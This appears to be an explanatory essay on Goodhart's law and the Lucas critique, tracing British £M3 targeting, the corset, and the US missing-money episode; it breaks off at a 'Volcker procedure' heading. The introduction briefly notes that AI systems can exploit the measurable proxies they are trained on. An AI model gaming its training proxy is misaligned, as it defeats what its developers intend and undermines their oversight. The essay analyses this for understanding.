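# Goodhart's Law and the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy: What Re-estimated Models Show About Correcting Proxies, and Where AI Differs

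## Goodhart's law, the Lucas critique and refitting

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England, and began as a 1975 remark about money and inflation. The Lucas critique, named after the American economist Robert Lucas, is a more formal argument from 1976 about why models fitted to past data are poor guides to the effects of new policies. Both arose because central banks had acted on equations that described the economy well, and some of those equations then stopped working.

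When an equation failed, central banks usually refitted it, which means they re-estimated it on new data from a period when the earlier version was already in use. They have done this for about fifty years, so there is a long record of what repeated correction can and cannot do for a flawed measure. AI developers now do something similar. They train systems on measurable proxies for what they want, and when a system exploits a proxy, they correct the proxy and train again. How far the monetary record applies to this practice depends on why the old equations failed.

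### How a central bank steers

A central bank's final goal is usually low and stable inflation, which it cannot set directly. Instead it sets an instrument, in most cases a short-term interest rate. A change in that rate affects borrowing, spending and hiring before it reaches prices, and the whole process can easily take more than a year. The bank therefore sees a mistake in the inflation figures only long after making it.

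A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the final goal because it is easier to observe or steer. When a central bank commits to steering a proxy, economists call it an intermediate target because it stands between the instrument and the goal. The most popular intermediate target in the 1970s was the money stock. There are several ways to count it, and each total is called a monetary aggregate. M1 is cash plus checking deposits. M2, M3 and the British version, sterling M3 (£M3), add savings deposits or wholesale deposits, which are large sums that firms and financial institutions place with banks. The choice of aggregate matters because moving money between types of account can change M1 without changing M3.

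Money seemed a sensible thing to watch because of an identity:

money × velocity = spending

Velocity is total spending divided by the money stock. If a country has £100 billion of money and spends £400 billion a year, velocity is 4. If the money stock then grows by 5% and velocity stays at 4, spending also grows by 5%. Spending always equals money times velocity, because velocity is defined that way, so the equation is useful for predicting spending only if someone can predict velocity.

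That was the job of the money demand equation, a fitted equation that predicts how much money people hold. Goodhart (2007), in *Whatever became of the Monetary Aggregates?*, writes it in its general form:

M/P = f(y, R, π) + w

M is the money stock and P the price level, so the left side is money measured by what it can buy. It depends on real output y, the interest rate R and inflation π, with an error w for everything else. If f is stable and w is small, velocity is predictable. Goodhart adds that so long as the central bank sets the interest rate, the public and the commercial banks determine the money stock by responding to R. A central bank that targeted money therefore relied on its fitted equations twice, first to predict how the interest rate would affect money and then to predict how money would affect spending.

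### Goodhart's remark

Goodhart told a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that any regularity seen in statistics "will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it in order to control something. His paper there, *Problems of monetary management* (1975), dealt with Britain's experience after a 1971 reform of monetary control. In the 1984 reprint, he calls that experience "troublesome and at times unhappy."

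In a retrospective entry titled *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart describes the sentence as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on some limited empirical observation, without the deeper analysis behind the Lucas critique. In an interview reported in Radix UK's *Big data*, he says he is better known for it than for what may be hundreds of serious articles.

Goodhart observed that each country adopting a monetary target tended to choose the aggregate that had, until then, kept the most stable relationship with nominal national income, and so with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. He thought some deterioration was to be expected after the oil shock, the jump in inflation and the property boom and bust of 1973–74, but he was struck that the breakdown looked most extreme in the aggregates that central banks had chosen. He quotes a line attributed to Governor Bouey of the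 Bank of Canada: "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us."

This is suggestive, but if a central bank compares five aggregates and picks the one with the best record, some of that record will be luck. Luck does not carry over, so the chosen aggregate would probably disappoint more than the others even if nobody changed their behaviour. The chronology is also loose. Most of the large economies adopted monetary targets only from around 1975, so much of what had failed by the time of the Sydney conference must have been relationships that central banks were watching or using informally. Goodhart's remark was a good hunch, made when there had been little time for the pattern to appear.

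Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, gives the example of wedding ring sales, which predict births a year or so later because couples buy rings, marry and have children. If a government restricts ring sales to reduce births, couples marry without rings or have children without marrying. The correlation then disappears because it depended on a custom that people had no reason to keep under the new policy. Steele also quotes Goodhart as reasoning that past relationships depended on the policy aims of the time, so nobody could count on them once the aims changed. This reasoning is close to the Lucas critique, and it suggests that Goodhart's "throwaway line" was somewhat less casual than he remembers.

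Goodhart considers his law broader than Lucas's argument in one respect, because it covers how the controllers may adjust to a target as well as how the people they control may. Authorities that have announced a target want to be seen to hit it, so they can change their own conduct or ignore it when the banks they regulate manipulate the figures.

The most familiar wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which is about the auditing of British universities. She was adapting Hoskin, who had written in *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996) that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure".

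Strathern's version is about a measure becoming less reliable, as exam results do when teachers teach to the test. Goodhart's is about a relationship between two quantities, such as money and spending, which can break down even when the money statistics are accurate. Strathern's wording, the popular one, also suggests that people are gaming the number, while Goodhart's leaves the cause open and includes the hedge "will tend to", which Strathern's drops. Anyone who relies on the popular version to interpret monetary history is likely to expect cheating, but whether it happened needs checking case by case.

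In his 2007 lecture, Goodhart says that people have credited him, "though without much justification", with undermining monetarism, the school that put control of the money supply at the centre of economic policy.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas supplied the analysis that Goodhart's sentence lacked. He was writing about the large econometric models of the day, systems of equations fitted to past data, which economists used to predict the effects of a tax cut or faster money growth. One equation in such a model might predict household spending from income. That equation summarises many decisions, which people make partly by guessing the future. Their guesses depend on how the authorities usually act, so when the authorities start to act differently, people change their guesses and their decisions, and the equation's coefficients change.

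The rule by which policy responds to events, as people understand it, is the policy regime. In Ljungqvist (2018), *Lucas Critique*, the error is to treat coefficients estimated from past data as fixed when they will change along with people's decision rules. In symbols, a model of the period looked like this:

next year's economy = F(this year's economy, policy, θ, chance)

where θ stands for the coefficients that the modeller estimates. Let λ describe the policy regime. Lucas's claim is that θ depends on λ. A modeller who estimates θ under the old λ, and then simulates a new λ with θ held fixed, is describing an economy that would never exist.

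Lucas granted that the models were well designed for short-term forecasting, but argued that success at forecasting had no bearing on whether a model could evaluate an untried policy. While the policy regime stays the same, so does θ, and the forecasts can be excellent. If someone then uses the model to justify a new policy, θ can change and the forecasts can fail.

One of his three examples was the Phillips curve, the relation between inflation and unemployment or spare capacity. David Glasner (2013) explains the model behind it in *The Lucas Critique Revisited*. Suppliers work in scattered markets, and each sees the price in its own market but can only guess at the general price level. Extra supply in a market equals β times the gap between the local price and the perceived general price, both in logarithms. When inflation comes as a surprise, suppliers everywhere mistake a general rise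 in prices for a rise in the relative price of their own product, and they produce more. A statistician would then find that inflation and output rise together. But if the government announces a policy of higher inflation, suppliers raise their guesses to match, the gap closes, and output stays where it was. The correlation depended on suppliers being surprised, so it disappears even though β hasn't changed.

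Glasner objects that the model has only one good and allows only one kind of mistake, which rules out by assumption every other way inflation might affect output. He compares this to proving that all triangles have equal sides by drawing one with three angles of 60 degrees. The objection is fair against anyone who takes the example as proof that policy cannot move output. It weakens the general warning less, because that warning depends only on expectations affecting some of the decisions behind the equation.

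The warning was also not wholly new, as Lucas acknowledged, and Central Banking's profile of Goodhart, *Lifetime achievement*, dates Goodhart's law slightly earlier than the Lucas critique. The two men disagree about what can be done. Steele calls Goodhart the more pessimistic, because Lucas offered forecasters a remedy, which was to build the model out of things that a change of policy does not affect and work out people's reactions from those. Economists call these things deep parameters. They are features of tastes, technology or constraints, and economists later built whole models around them.

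### A worked example with wages

Suppose that workers and employers set wages once a year and simply want pay to keep up with prices. (Leave productivity aside.) They need a forecast of inflation. Experience has taught them that a fraction ρ of last year's inflation carries over into this year, so they expect

expected inflation = ρ × last year's inflation

and they raise wages by that much. The size of ρ depends on the central bank. If the bank lets inflation linger, ρ is high. If it stamps inflation out quickly, ρ is low.

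Under a lenient regime with ρ = 0.9, an economist who fits wage growth to last year's inflation will find a coefficient of 0.9 and a very good fit. With inflation at 10%, the equation predicts wage growth of 9%. A new regime then lowers ρ to 0.2, and the wage setters understand this, so after a year of 10% inflation they raise wages by 2%. The old equation still predicts 9%, which is seven percentage points too high. The economist made no mistake in fitting it, and nobody was gaming anything. Under both regimes, the wage setters expected whatever inflation the central bank would in fact allow.

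Refitting does find the 0.2, but only after data from the new regime arrive, and the old data can distort the estimate. Suppose the economist has ten years of data from the old regime and two from the new, with inflation of similar size throughout, and fits one coefficient to all twelve. The estimate is about 0.78, which still predicts wage growth of nearly 8%. Dropping the ten old years brings the estimate closer to 0.2, but it then rests on only two observations. The central bank faces this choice during the changeover, when it most needs the equation.

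The coefficient of 0.2 also holds only for the new regime. A central bank that took it for a fixed fact about wage setters might reason that 10% inflation adds only 2% to wages, so a burst of inflation would do little harm. If the bank then tolerated one, inflation would linger, wage setters would notice, ρ would climb back towards 0.9, and the refitted equation would fail too. The example also assumes that people believe in the new regime at once. If they doubt it, the coefficient stays near 0.9 until experience persuades them, and an economist who assumed instant belief would underestimate how much inflation raises wages.

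Wage equations estimated from actual data do seem to shift in this way. Alogoskoufis and Smith, in *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, used annual figures for Britain from 1857 to 1987 and for the United States from 1892 to 1987. With two different models of the Phillips curve, they found that the coefficients of wage equations shifted by sizeable and statistically significant amounts when the process generating price inflation changed, as Lucas's argument predicts. The two major shifts came in 1914, when countries left the classical gold standard, and in the late 1960s, when the Bretton Woods system, which tied currencies to the dollar and the dollar to gold, was breaking down. But two major shifts in over a century are not many, and the first coincided with the outbreak of a world war, which changed much about labour markets besides expected inflation.

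### Three ways to fail

The trouble with dating a break to 1914 is a general one. A coefficient that has moved does not come with a label giving the reason, and a fitted relation can fail in use for at least three different reasons. (A relation that was a fluke from the start is another matter, since there was nothing there to fail.)

**People respond to its use.** In a strategic response, people change their behaviour because a policy or measure is in use. Examples are the couples who marry without rings, the wage setters who revise ρ, the bank that shifts deposits into a form the targeted aggregate leaves out, and the official who lets it. Some of these people intend to defeat the policy and others don't, but in every case the relation failed because of its use or the policy built on it. Refitting gives an estimate that is right for the present regime but may stop being right when the central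 bank acts on it.

**The world changes for reasons other than policy.** An oil shock, or cheaper computers that make it easier to manage with less cash, would shift the relation even if the central bank had never used it. Refitting works in this case. Once enough new data have come in, the new equation is as good as the old one was, and acting on it doesn't make it less accurate. The remaining risks are the delay and the chance that the world changes again before the refit is done.

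**Successful control removes the variation that revealed the relation.** A thermostat gives the idea. In a well-controlled house the boiler burns a lot of fuel on cold days and little on mild ones, while the rooms stay at 20 degrees. Anyone who compared fuel with room temperature would find no connection and might conclude that boilers do not heat houses. For a central bank, suppose that

inflation = s − 0.5 × r

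where s is whatever shock is pushing prices up, r is the interest rate, and everything is a deviation from its normal level. A bank that sees each shock coming and wants inflation at its normal level will set r = 2s. Inflation then never moves. An economist who regresses it on the interest rate gets a slope of zero, although the true effect is still −0.5. More data will not help, because every new year comes from the same controlled system. And if the bank believed the estimate and stopped reacting, each shock would pass straight through into inflation. No real bank controls inflation this well, so in practice the estimate comes out weak or misleading more often than exactly zero. Still, this is a case where refitting can take a model that was right and make it wrong.

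All three look alike in a single coefficient, so telling them apart takes outside evidence. If people are responding to a target, the break should come at about the time the target does, and it should be worse in the targeted aggregate than in closely related ones. Goodhart thought he saw this pattern, with the caveat about luck. If the world has changed independently of the target, the untargeted aggregates should break too, and so should the aggregates of countries that had no target. If control has hidden the relation, the relation should reappear when control loosens, or in places that the central bank's policy does not smooth out, such as single regions of a country. Many real cases are mixtures. A bank may invent a new kind of account partly because computers have become cheap and partly because regulation has made the old kind unattractive, and the people involved may not agree on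 which mattered more.

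## Britain's broad money target, 1971–1987

Goodhart drew his 1975 remark from Britain's troubles with M3 after 1971. He had helped write the research that made money look dependable. Most senior officials at the Bank of England and the Treasury thought then that the quantity of money mattered little, but the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial difficulty, had pressed them to take it more seriously after the pound's devaluation in 1967. In *The importance of money* (1970), Goodhart and Crockett argued that how far a central bank should rely on controlling money depends on how readily people swap it for other financial assets and how stable that readiness is. *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) describes their first results as suggesting "quite a stable relationship". Lionel Price, also at the Bank, went further in March 1972 and called equations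 estimating this relationship accurate enough to be "a useful guide for monetary policy".

The Bank's evidence on the demand for money was thin. Hacche compared its successive estimates in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (1974), and they disagreed. One of Price's equations implied that a 1% rise in real income would eventually raise holdings of M3 by about 2.5%, while Hacche's figure was less than 0.5%. Part of the gap came from revised data and a different method. Still, anyone using such an equation to set policy would have needed to know which figure to believe.

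### The 1971 reform

By the time Price's paper appeared, the banking system it described had already gone. Until 1971 the authorities put ceilings on bank lending, and the big high-street banks, called clearing banks, ran a cartel that paid depositors a standard 2 percentage points below the Bank's official interest rate. A reform called Competition and Credit Control ended both in September 1971. The clearing banks could now bid against other banks for wholesale deposits, and they began to issue certificates of deposit in their own names. (A certificate of deposit is a receipt for a large deposit, which the holder can sell before the deposit matures.)

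The reform was meant to increase competition and make interest rates more flexible. Competition did increase, but politicians disliked raising rates. M3 grew by more than 60% in the two years after October 1971, according to *The long road to 1981*, a history drawn from Treasury and Bank files.

### Hacche's test and his repair

Hacche wanted to know whether the old equations could have predicted this. He fitted them to quarterly data from the end of 1963 to the third quarter of 1971, in a form that lets people adjust gradually:

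log(M/P) = b₀ + b₁ log(Y) + b₂ log(1 + r) + γ log(M₋₁/P)

M/P is again money measured by what it can buy, Y is real income, r is the interest rate on some alternative to money, and M₋₁ is the money stock a quarter earlier. The coefficient γ measures how slowly people adjust. For M3 it was 0.64, so each quarter people closed 36% of the gap between the money they had and the money they wanted.

He then used the equations to forecast the ten quarters from the end of 1971 to the start of 1974. The test was generous because he fed in the actual income, prices and interest rates for each quarter and the previous quarter's actual money stock, so errors could not build up. The M3 equation predicted too little money in nine quarters out of ten. In eight of them the error was statistically significant, at more than twice the equation's standard error of just under 1%. The equation for companies' holdings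 of M3 did about as badly, and in the third quarter of 1973 it missed by over 11%. The M1 equation made only two significant errors.

Hacche's explanation was that the M3 equation omitted the interest paid on money itself. Before 1971 the clearing banks' cartel had tied deposit rates to the official rate, so the data could hardly have shown what would happen once banks competed on deposit rates. When market rates rose in 1973, the equation predicted that people would move out of money and into assets that paid more. But those assets now included wholesale deposits, which were part of M3, and companies increased their holdings of them. M1, which contained no time deposits, was largely unaffected. The explanation also fits Canada, where a 1967 law had abolished a similar cartel and the money figures then followed much the same pattern.

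Some of the growth in M3 came from large companies borrowing from one bank and depositing the money at another, which bankers called round tripping. This was profitable when wholesale deposit rates, which moved daily, rose above overdraft rates, which banks were slow to change. For example, a company that borrowed £10 million on overdraft at 11% and deposited it at another bank at 12% would earn £100,000 a year. M3 would rise by £10 million with no increase in spending. Hacche thought round tripping caused sharp movements in M3 in 1972 and 1973, though probably not lasting ones.

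He first tried to repair the equation by refitting it with data to the end of 1972, which added five quarters from the new system. The coefficient γ rose to 1.013, which made no sense because a value above one means that people move away from the amount of money they want to hold. He then added the interest rate on certificates of deposit, setting it to zero before the reform. This worked much better. γ fell back to 0.82, and only one of his forecasts for the next five quarters had a significant error.

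There are reasons to discount that success. Hacche tried four versions of the new variable and chose one partly on its forecasts, so the forecasts were no longer an independent test. The other coefficients had also changed. The long-run effect of income on M3 had roughly doubled, which he took as a sign that the new interest rate did not explain everything that had gone wrong. He warned that five quarters might mostly reflect the changeover, including a tax loophole that had made certificates of deposit attractive until the 1973 Budget closed it. He also thought it unwise to count on stable money demand whenever the rules for banks were changing. His one significant forecast error came in the first quarter of 1974, just after the Bank had changed the rules again by introducing a new control on deposits, although short-time working in industry also affected that quarter's figures.

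### The corset

The new control was the supplementary special deposits scheme, known as the corset. Bank lending to the private sector had grown by 33% in 1973, and the banks had financed it by bidding for wholesale deposits. The corset was meant to make that bidding unprofitable. It had three rounds. The first began in December 1973 and ended in February 1975, the second ran from November 1976 to August 1977, and the third started in June 1978 and lasted two years.

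*The supplementary special deposits scheme* (1982), a review the Bank of England wrote after the scheme ended, describes how it limited the growth of banks' interest-bearing deposits. The Bank measured each bank's deposits of this kind over a base period and set a rate at which they could grow. In the third round, this was 4% up to the autumn of 1978 and 1% a month after that. A bank that exceeded the limit had to place part of the excess with the Bank of England, which paid no interest on it. From November 1974, that part was 5% of excess growth up to 3%, 25% of excess growth from 3% to 5%, and 50% of anything above that.

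Suppose a bank in the top band raises another £100 at 14%. It gives £50 to the Bank of England and has £50 left to lend, so it must charge 28% on the loan just to cover the £14 of interest it owes its depositor.

It could, however, help the borrower without taking a deposit at all:

1. The company that wanted to borrow wrote a bill, which is a promise to pay a fixed sum on a later date.
2. The bank "accepted" the bill, which means that it guaranteed payment.
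3. Another company bought the bill with cash that it would otherwise have put into a certificate of deposit.

The borrower got its money, and the buyer got an asset about as safe and as easy to sell as the certificate. The bank had only given a guarantee, so there was no deposit for the corset to penalise or for the money statistics to include.

Officials and brokers called the total of such bills held outside the banks the "bill leak". The Bank of England put it at £350 million before the first round and £500 million at its end. The second round made little difference, but demand for credit was weak then and few banks were near their limits. In the third round, the leak grew from £150 million in early 1978 to nearly £2,700 million in the second quarter of 1980, then fell to less than £500 million after the Bank lifted the corset. The timing of this rise and fall is hard to explain by anything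 except the corset.

Banks could also lend to discount houses, specialist dealers in short-term bills, and subtract some of those loans from their controlled total. Banks below a certain size were exempt, and in the third round they grew unusually fast. After the government abolished exchange controls in October 1979, companies could move their sterling deposits and loans to banks abroad. The Governor of the Bank asked British banks not to use their offshore branches in this way, but he had no power over foreign banks.

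Some banks also expected the corset to return in 1978 and built up deposits in advance, because a bank with more deposits in the base period would have a higher limit. Between July 1977 and June 1978 the controlled deposits grew by 21% while £M3 grew by 14%. The Bank countered by choosing a base period that had already ended when it announced the third round.

When the corset ended in June 1980, business returned to the banks' books. In the month to mid-July, the bill leak fell by £1,000 million, private deposits rose by £3,000 million and £M3 grew by more than 5%. Over three months £M3 grew by more than 7%, the bottom of the government's target range for a whole year. Officials had expected a much smaller rebound, and they could not tell how much of it was new money and how much was old business returning.

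A better statistic could correct some of the distortion. City analysts added the bill leak back to £M3 to get an "adjusted" figure, and from September 1979 the Bank of England published figures for the leak itself. The Bank could also have penalised accepted bills along with deposits, but it thought this would make matters worse. Large companies might have lent directly to one another, or issued bills without a bank's guarantee, and nobody would have been able to count them. Analysts could correct the measure as long as nobody tried to control the corrected version. The Bank doubted that the authorities could restrict any definition of money without people finding a close substitute.

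The corset had some success. The Bank found that it made banks bid less aggressively for deposits, and argued that a temporary control can have a real effect because substitutes take time to set up. On that view, the authorities would have to replace each control every few years, before market participants learned to avoid it.

### £M3 as a target

In July 1976, during a run on the pound, the Chancellor, Denis Healey, announced that M3 should grow by about 12% over the financial year. In December, as part of an agreement with the IMF, he replaced this with a published target range of 9–13% for £M3, which leaves out deposits in foreign currencies. He later wrote that he had published the targets "largely to placate the financial markets". Retail price inflation was about 15% at the end of 1976, peaked at 18% in June 1977 and had fallen to about 8% by April 1978, when the £M3 target range became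 8–12%.

*British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* (Hotson, 2010) reports that the Bank had not found a new equation for £M3 by then. Hotson joined the Bank as a junior economist in 1978 and worked in the group that forecast the money figures. In September 1977 two of the group's economists, Richard Coghlan and Lesley Smith, tried to update the M3 equation and reported in an internal note that there was "no obvious simple, single equation" for it. The government kept the target anyway. Hotson says that the targets were never based on a fitted equation, and that economists who have spent decades testing such equations tend to forget this.

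What officials used was an accounting identity:

growth in £M3 = government borrowing − government debt sold outside the banks + bank lending in sterling + net flows from abroad

An accounting identity can't break down, but it also doesn't show how £M3 affects spending. This one was attractive because it included government borrowing, so a limit on £M3 was also an argument for limiting the deficit. Hotson calls the system "a conceit intended to shackle the state's spending bureaucracies." The official files support his view. In 1975 Kit McMahon, a director of the Bank, recommended money targets as a way to put "a tighter rope round the Chancellor's neck".

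Hotson's point needs qualifying, because a government that aims for money to grow more slowly than national income, and expects inflation to fall as a result, is assuming that velocity will not change much. That assumption matters even if nobody writes it down as an equation. It mattered less under Healey, who reset the target every year and could explain an overshoot to the markets, than under the next government.

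Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives took office in May 1979, set a target range of 7–11% for broad money growth, and raised the official interest rate to a record 17% by November. In March 1980 they launched the Medium-Term Financial Strategy, which committed them to lower the range by one percentage point a year until it reached 4–8% in 1983/84. Inflation was then close to 20%, so the first year's range was far more demanding than any of Healey's.

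From June 1979 to April 1980, £M3 grew by 9.6%, within its target range of 7–11%. But the corset was in force throughout and the bill leak was nearing its peak, so bank business actually grew faster than £M3. The range was again 7–11% for February 1980 to April 1981, but £M3 grew by 19.1%.

Judged by £M3, monetary policy was far too loose, but nearly every other indicator suggested it was tight. The economy was in a deep recession, M1 was growing slowly, and the high pound had made British industry about 40% less competitive. Inflation peaked at 22% in May 1980 and had fallen to 13% by January 1981. The Governor, Gordon Richardson, compared £M3 to a thermometer that reads warm when there is frost on the trees. High interest rates may have pushed £M3 up for a time, because companies short of cash borrowed more to pay the interest. The government cut the official rate by one percentage point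 in July 1980 and by two more in November, although £M3 was well above its target range.

Terry Burns, the Treasury's chief economic adviser, saw two ways to interpret the year. The extra money might be harmless in a recession with a strong pound, or it might sit in people's accounts until interest rates fell and then cause inflation. Inflation came down during Geoffrey Howe's time as Chancellor, from 1979 to 1983, which favours the first interpretation.

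The government then gave up the £M3 target gradually. The 1981 Budget kept it but let officials also consider narrower aggregates, real interest rates and the exchange rate. Nigel Lawson, Howe's successor, suspended the target in October 1985. In 1986 he set one last range, of 11–15%, but £M3 exceeded even that as banks moved into mortgage lending. The 1987 Budget set no broad money target, and the government turned to holding the pound steady against the German mark. It adopted an inflation target in 1992.

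### How much of this was Goodhart's law?

The M3 equation began to fail in late 1971, almost five years before the government published a target, so the failure can't have been a response to that target. Healey recalled that officials had worked to undisclosed targets since 1973, but those also came after the errors began, and companies could not have responded to targets they didn't know about. They were responding to the better rates that banks offered after the reform. This is closer to Lucas's argument than to the popular version of Goodhart's law, because a change of policy altered people's decisions and nobody was trying to defeat a measure. Refitting the equation might have worked if the new system had stayed unchanged for ten years, but the authorities imposed and lifted the corset three times in the first nine.

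Britain also chose to target £M3 even though M1 had the better record, whereas Goodhart described policymakers picking the aggregate with the steadiest record. Coghlan published an M1 equation in 1978 that had held up reasonably well through the decade. The Bank had proposed in November 1977 to target M1 alongside £M3, but a Treasury official objected that this would give the Bank "a much stronger say in interest rate policy", and the Treasury got its way. £M3's record was already bad when the government chose it, so the argument that the chosen aggregate was bound to disappoint because it owed its good record partly to luck doesn't apply.

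The M1 equations broke down as well, a few years later. Banks began to pay interest on current accounts, and people left savings in them. When John Trundle of the Bank of England updated the equations in 1982, he found them "useless for policy", as he told Hotson. M1 had been at most a minor target, and only recently. If targeting had been the main cause of the breakdowns, the M1 equations should have held up better.

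Goodhart's law fits the corset. The authorities penalised a particular kind of deposit, banks and companies moved their business into close substitutes, and the money figures lost much of their meaning. Lawson, then a junior Treasury minister, conceded in a written parliamentary answer (Hansard, 1980) that the corset had distorted £M3 "significantly", though he thought its end had largely cured the problem. Even here, banks and companies were not quite responding to the target, because the Bank had designed the corset in 1973, before any target for £M3 existed, and the penalties fell on a somewhat different total. The corset also explains only part of the 1980–81 overshoot. *The long road to 1981* reports a breakdown by the economist David Cobham, who attributes the overshoot first to government borrowing far above plan, and then to a smaller excess of bank lending, which came partly from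 the end of the corset and partly from companies squeezed by the recession.

The authorities themselves also responded to the target, as one would expect from Goodhart's broader reading of his law. When a pension fund buys a government bond, it pays from its bank deposit, and £M3 falls. In the early 1980s the government sold more bonds than it needed to cover its borrowing, a practice called overfunding, because this held £M3 down without higher interest rates. Some people at the Bank doubted that overfunding did any good. After Lawson announced its end in his 1985 Budget, £M3 began to overshoot again, and he suspended the target within months.

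Two economists, Michael Artis and Mervyn Lewis, argued in 1974 that the demand for money had not shifted in the first breakdown, in 1971–73. They thought that more money had been created than people wanted, and that people had not yet got rid of the excess. Hacche replied that an excess should have shown up in M1 too, and that it was unclear how one could have arisen when the Bank set interest rates and did not directly control the quantity of money. These are good objections, but inflation then rose to over 25% in 1975, roughly as people who believed in an excess would have predicted. While M3 was growing rapidly, a Treasury minister, John Nott, had wanted officials to play it down and "emphasise its fickle nature". M1, whose equation still worked, had grown by only 5% or so in 1973, so officials watching it would have seen little sign of the coming inflation. If Artis and Lewis were right,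 the M3 figures were a useful signal that officials ignored because an equation had failed. However, the oil shock came in the middle of the same period, so the inflation of 1975 cannot settle the argument.

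## The United States and M1, 1974–2000

In the United States the M1 equation failed first, whereas in Britain it held up through the 1970s while the M3 equation failed. The American failure came just as the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the country's central bank, was starting to set ranges for money growth. Its policy committee began in 1974 with short-run "ranges of tolerance" for M1 and M2, as Bernanke recounts in *Monetary Aggregates and Monetary Policy at the Federal Reserve* (2006), a speech he gave as the Fed's chairman. In 1975 it began reporting annual target ranges to Congress.

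### The missing money

The standard American equation came from a theory about the cost of managing cash. Someone who keeps money in a checking account gives up interest, but pays a cost b, in fees or trouble, each time they move money out of an asset that earns interest. If they make T worth of payments a year and the interest rate is r, the cheapest average balance is

M = √(bT / 2r)

Someone whose payments quadruple therefore needs only twice as much money. Stephen Goldfeld, an economist at Princeton, turned this into a fitted equation much like Hacche's. His equation predicted M1 from real output, two interest rates and the previous quarter's money stock, and in 1973 he found it stable enough to use for forecasting.

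Three years later Goldfeld (1976), in *The Case of the Missing Money*, refitted the equation to data from 1952 to the end of 1973 and used it to forecast the next ten quarters. One set of forecasts used the actual money stock from the quarter before, as Hacche had done, and the other used only the equation's own previous forecast. The equation predicted too much money every time.

| Quarter | Actual M1 | Overprediction with correction each quarter | Overprediction without correction |
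|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 Q1 | 244.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1974 Q4 | 232.3 | 4.2 | 9.5 |
| 1975 Q2 | 228.6 | 1.0 | 14.0 |
| 1975 Q4 | 226.1 | 7.0 | 19.4 |
| 1976 Q2 | 227.9 | 3.7 | 22.3 |

*Billions of dollars at 1972 prices.*

By the second quarter of 1976, the uncorrected forecast was 9.8% too high, or nearly $30 billion in 1976 prices. The same equation, fitted only to data up to mid-1971, had been off by 2.6% at the end of a ten-quarter forecast.

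The corrected forecast for that quarter was only 1.6% too high, but all ten corrected errors were in the same direction and averaged $3.8 billion, so the equation was still faulty. The correction made the fault harder to see because it reset the starting point each quarter, but it didn't change the coefficients. A central bank that sets a target for the coming year also can't use this kind of correction, because it doesn't yet know the money stock for the quarters in between.

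Some economists thought the money demand equation was irrelevant and preferred to predict spending directly from money growth, with an equation developed at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, the most monetarist of the Fed's twelve regional banks. Goldfeld fitted a version of that equation to data up to 1972, and it understated the rise in national spending over the year to mid-1976 by $107 billion.

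### Repairing the equation

Goldfeld found that the equation for currency still worked reasonably well. The problem was with checking deposits, mainly those of businesses. He tried to repair the equation with other measures of transactions, household wealth, past inflation and different interest rates, but most helped only a little.

His best correction used the highest interest rate reached so far. A firm that has learned to manage its cash tightly when rates are high will probably keep doing so after they fall, so a past peak can permanently reduce money holdings. With this variable and another based on the value of checks written, the error for mid-1976 was 2.2%, compared with 8.7% in a slightly revised version of the basic equation.

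Goldfeld then tested how well the repaired equations would have forecast in earlier years. He refitted them to data ending in 1966, 1967 and so on, and forecast a year ahead each time. In most years before 1974, the basic equation, or a version that added wealth, did better than the repaired ones. The repaired equations also did worse than the basic one in the latest year, which ended in mid-1976, and he called them "a mirage" of an explanation.

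Refitting the basic equation had mixed results. When Goldfeld included the data for 1974 and 1975, the error in a forecast three quarters ahead fell from $9.8 billion to $3.4 billion, but some coefficients became strange, as Hacche's had in Britain. Goldfeld thought it possible that money demand had moved to a lower level and that the old equation would predict changes well from there. He doubted it, but for a while it looked right. *Financial Innovation and the Monetary Aggregates* (Porter, Simpson and Mauskopf, 1979), a study by three Fed economists, followed a similar M1 equation for longer. Its forecast was 11.2% too high in the second quarter of 1977, and the error stayed within a tenth of a percentage point of that for the next five quarters. Taking 11% off the forecast would have worked very well for more than a year, but by the first quarter of 1979 the error was 15.5%.

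Porter and colleagues thought companies had become better at managing cash. For example, a firm could pay its bills from an account at a remote bank that received a single delivery of checks from the Fed early each day. By about noon the firm knew exactly how much it had to cover and could invest the rest. High interest rates made the effort worthwhile. Large companies had begun to change their methods around 1973, and many smaller ones followed in the late 1970s.

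### Redefining money

If people had moved their money into close substitutes, the Fed could try counting those too. Porter and colleagues added two of them to M1, repurchase agreements and money market funds. In a repurchase agreement, a company in effect lends cash to a bank for a very short time, often overnight, with securities as collateral. Money market funds were investment funds that usually let customers write checks. With both included, the error for early 1979 fell from 15.5% to 6.1%. But most of the remaining error had built up by early 1976, so the wider total did little to explain the original breakdown. Some of the cash in these assets had probably also come from savings accounts, in which case the better fit was partly accidental.

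M2 was another candidate. Goldfeld's M2 equation was off by only 0.8% in mid-1976, but he warned against relying on it because he had not tested it as thoroughly as the M1 equation. The Fed was already giving M2 more weight. By early 1979, the conventional M2 equation that Porter and colleagues used was off by 10%.

The spread of NOW (negotiable order of withdrawal) accounts made it unclear what M1 should include. American law had long banned interest on ordinary checking accounts, and Regulation Q capped the rates on other deposits. A NOW account paid interest, up to a ceiling, and let its owner write withdrawal orders that worked like checks. NOW accounts began in New England in the 1970s and became available nationwide in January 1981.

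In 1980 the Fed split M1 into M1-A, which was currency and ordinary checking deposits, and M1-B, which also included NOW accounts and similar deposits. If a family moved $1,000 from an ordinary checking account into a NOW account, M1-A fell by $1,000 and M1-B stayed the same. If the money came from a savings account, M1-A stayed the same and M1-B rose by $1,000. The family's spending need not have changed in either case. To correct for this, the Fed's staff estimated how much of the money in NOW accounts had come from savings and subtracted it from M1-B to get an aggregate called shift-adjusted M1-B.

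The adjustment was hard to get right. Judd (1983), of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, concluded that the nationwide accounts had raised the demand for M1 by no more than 3% in 1981, and cited evidence that the effect might have been close to zero. This uncertainty was about as large as a whole target range, since the ranges were only two to three percentage points wide when the Fed began announcing annual targets.

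### The Volcker procedure

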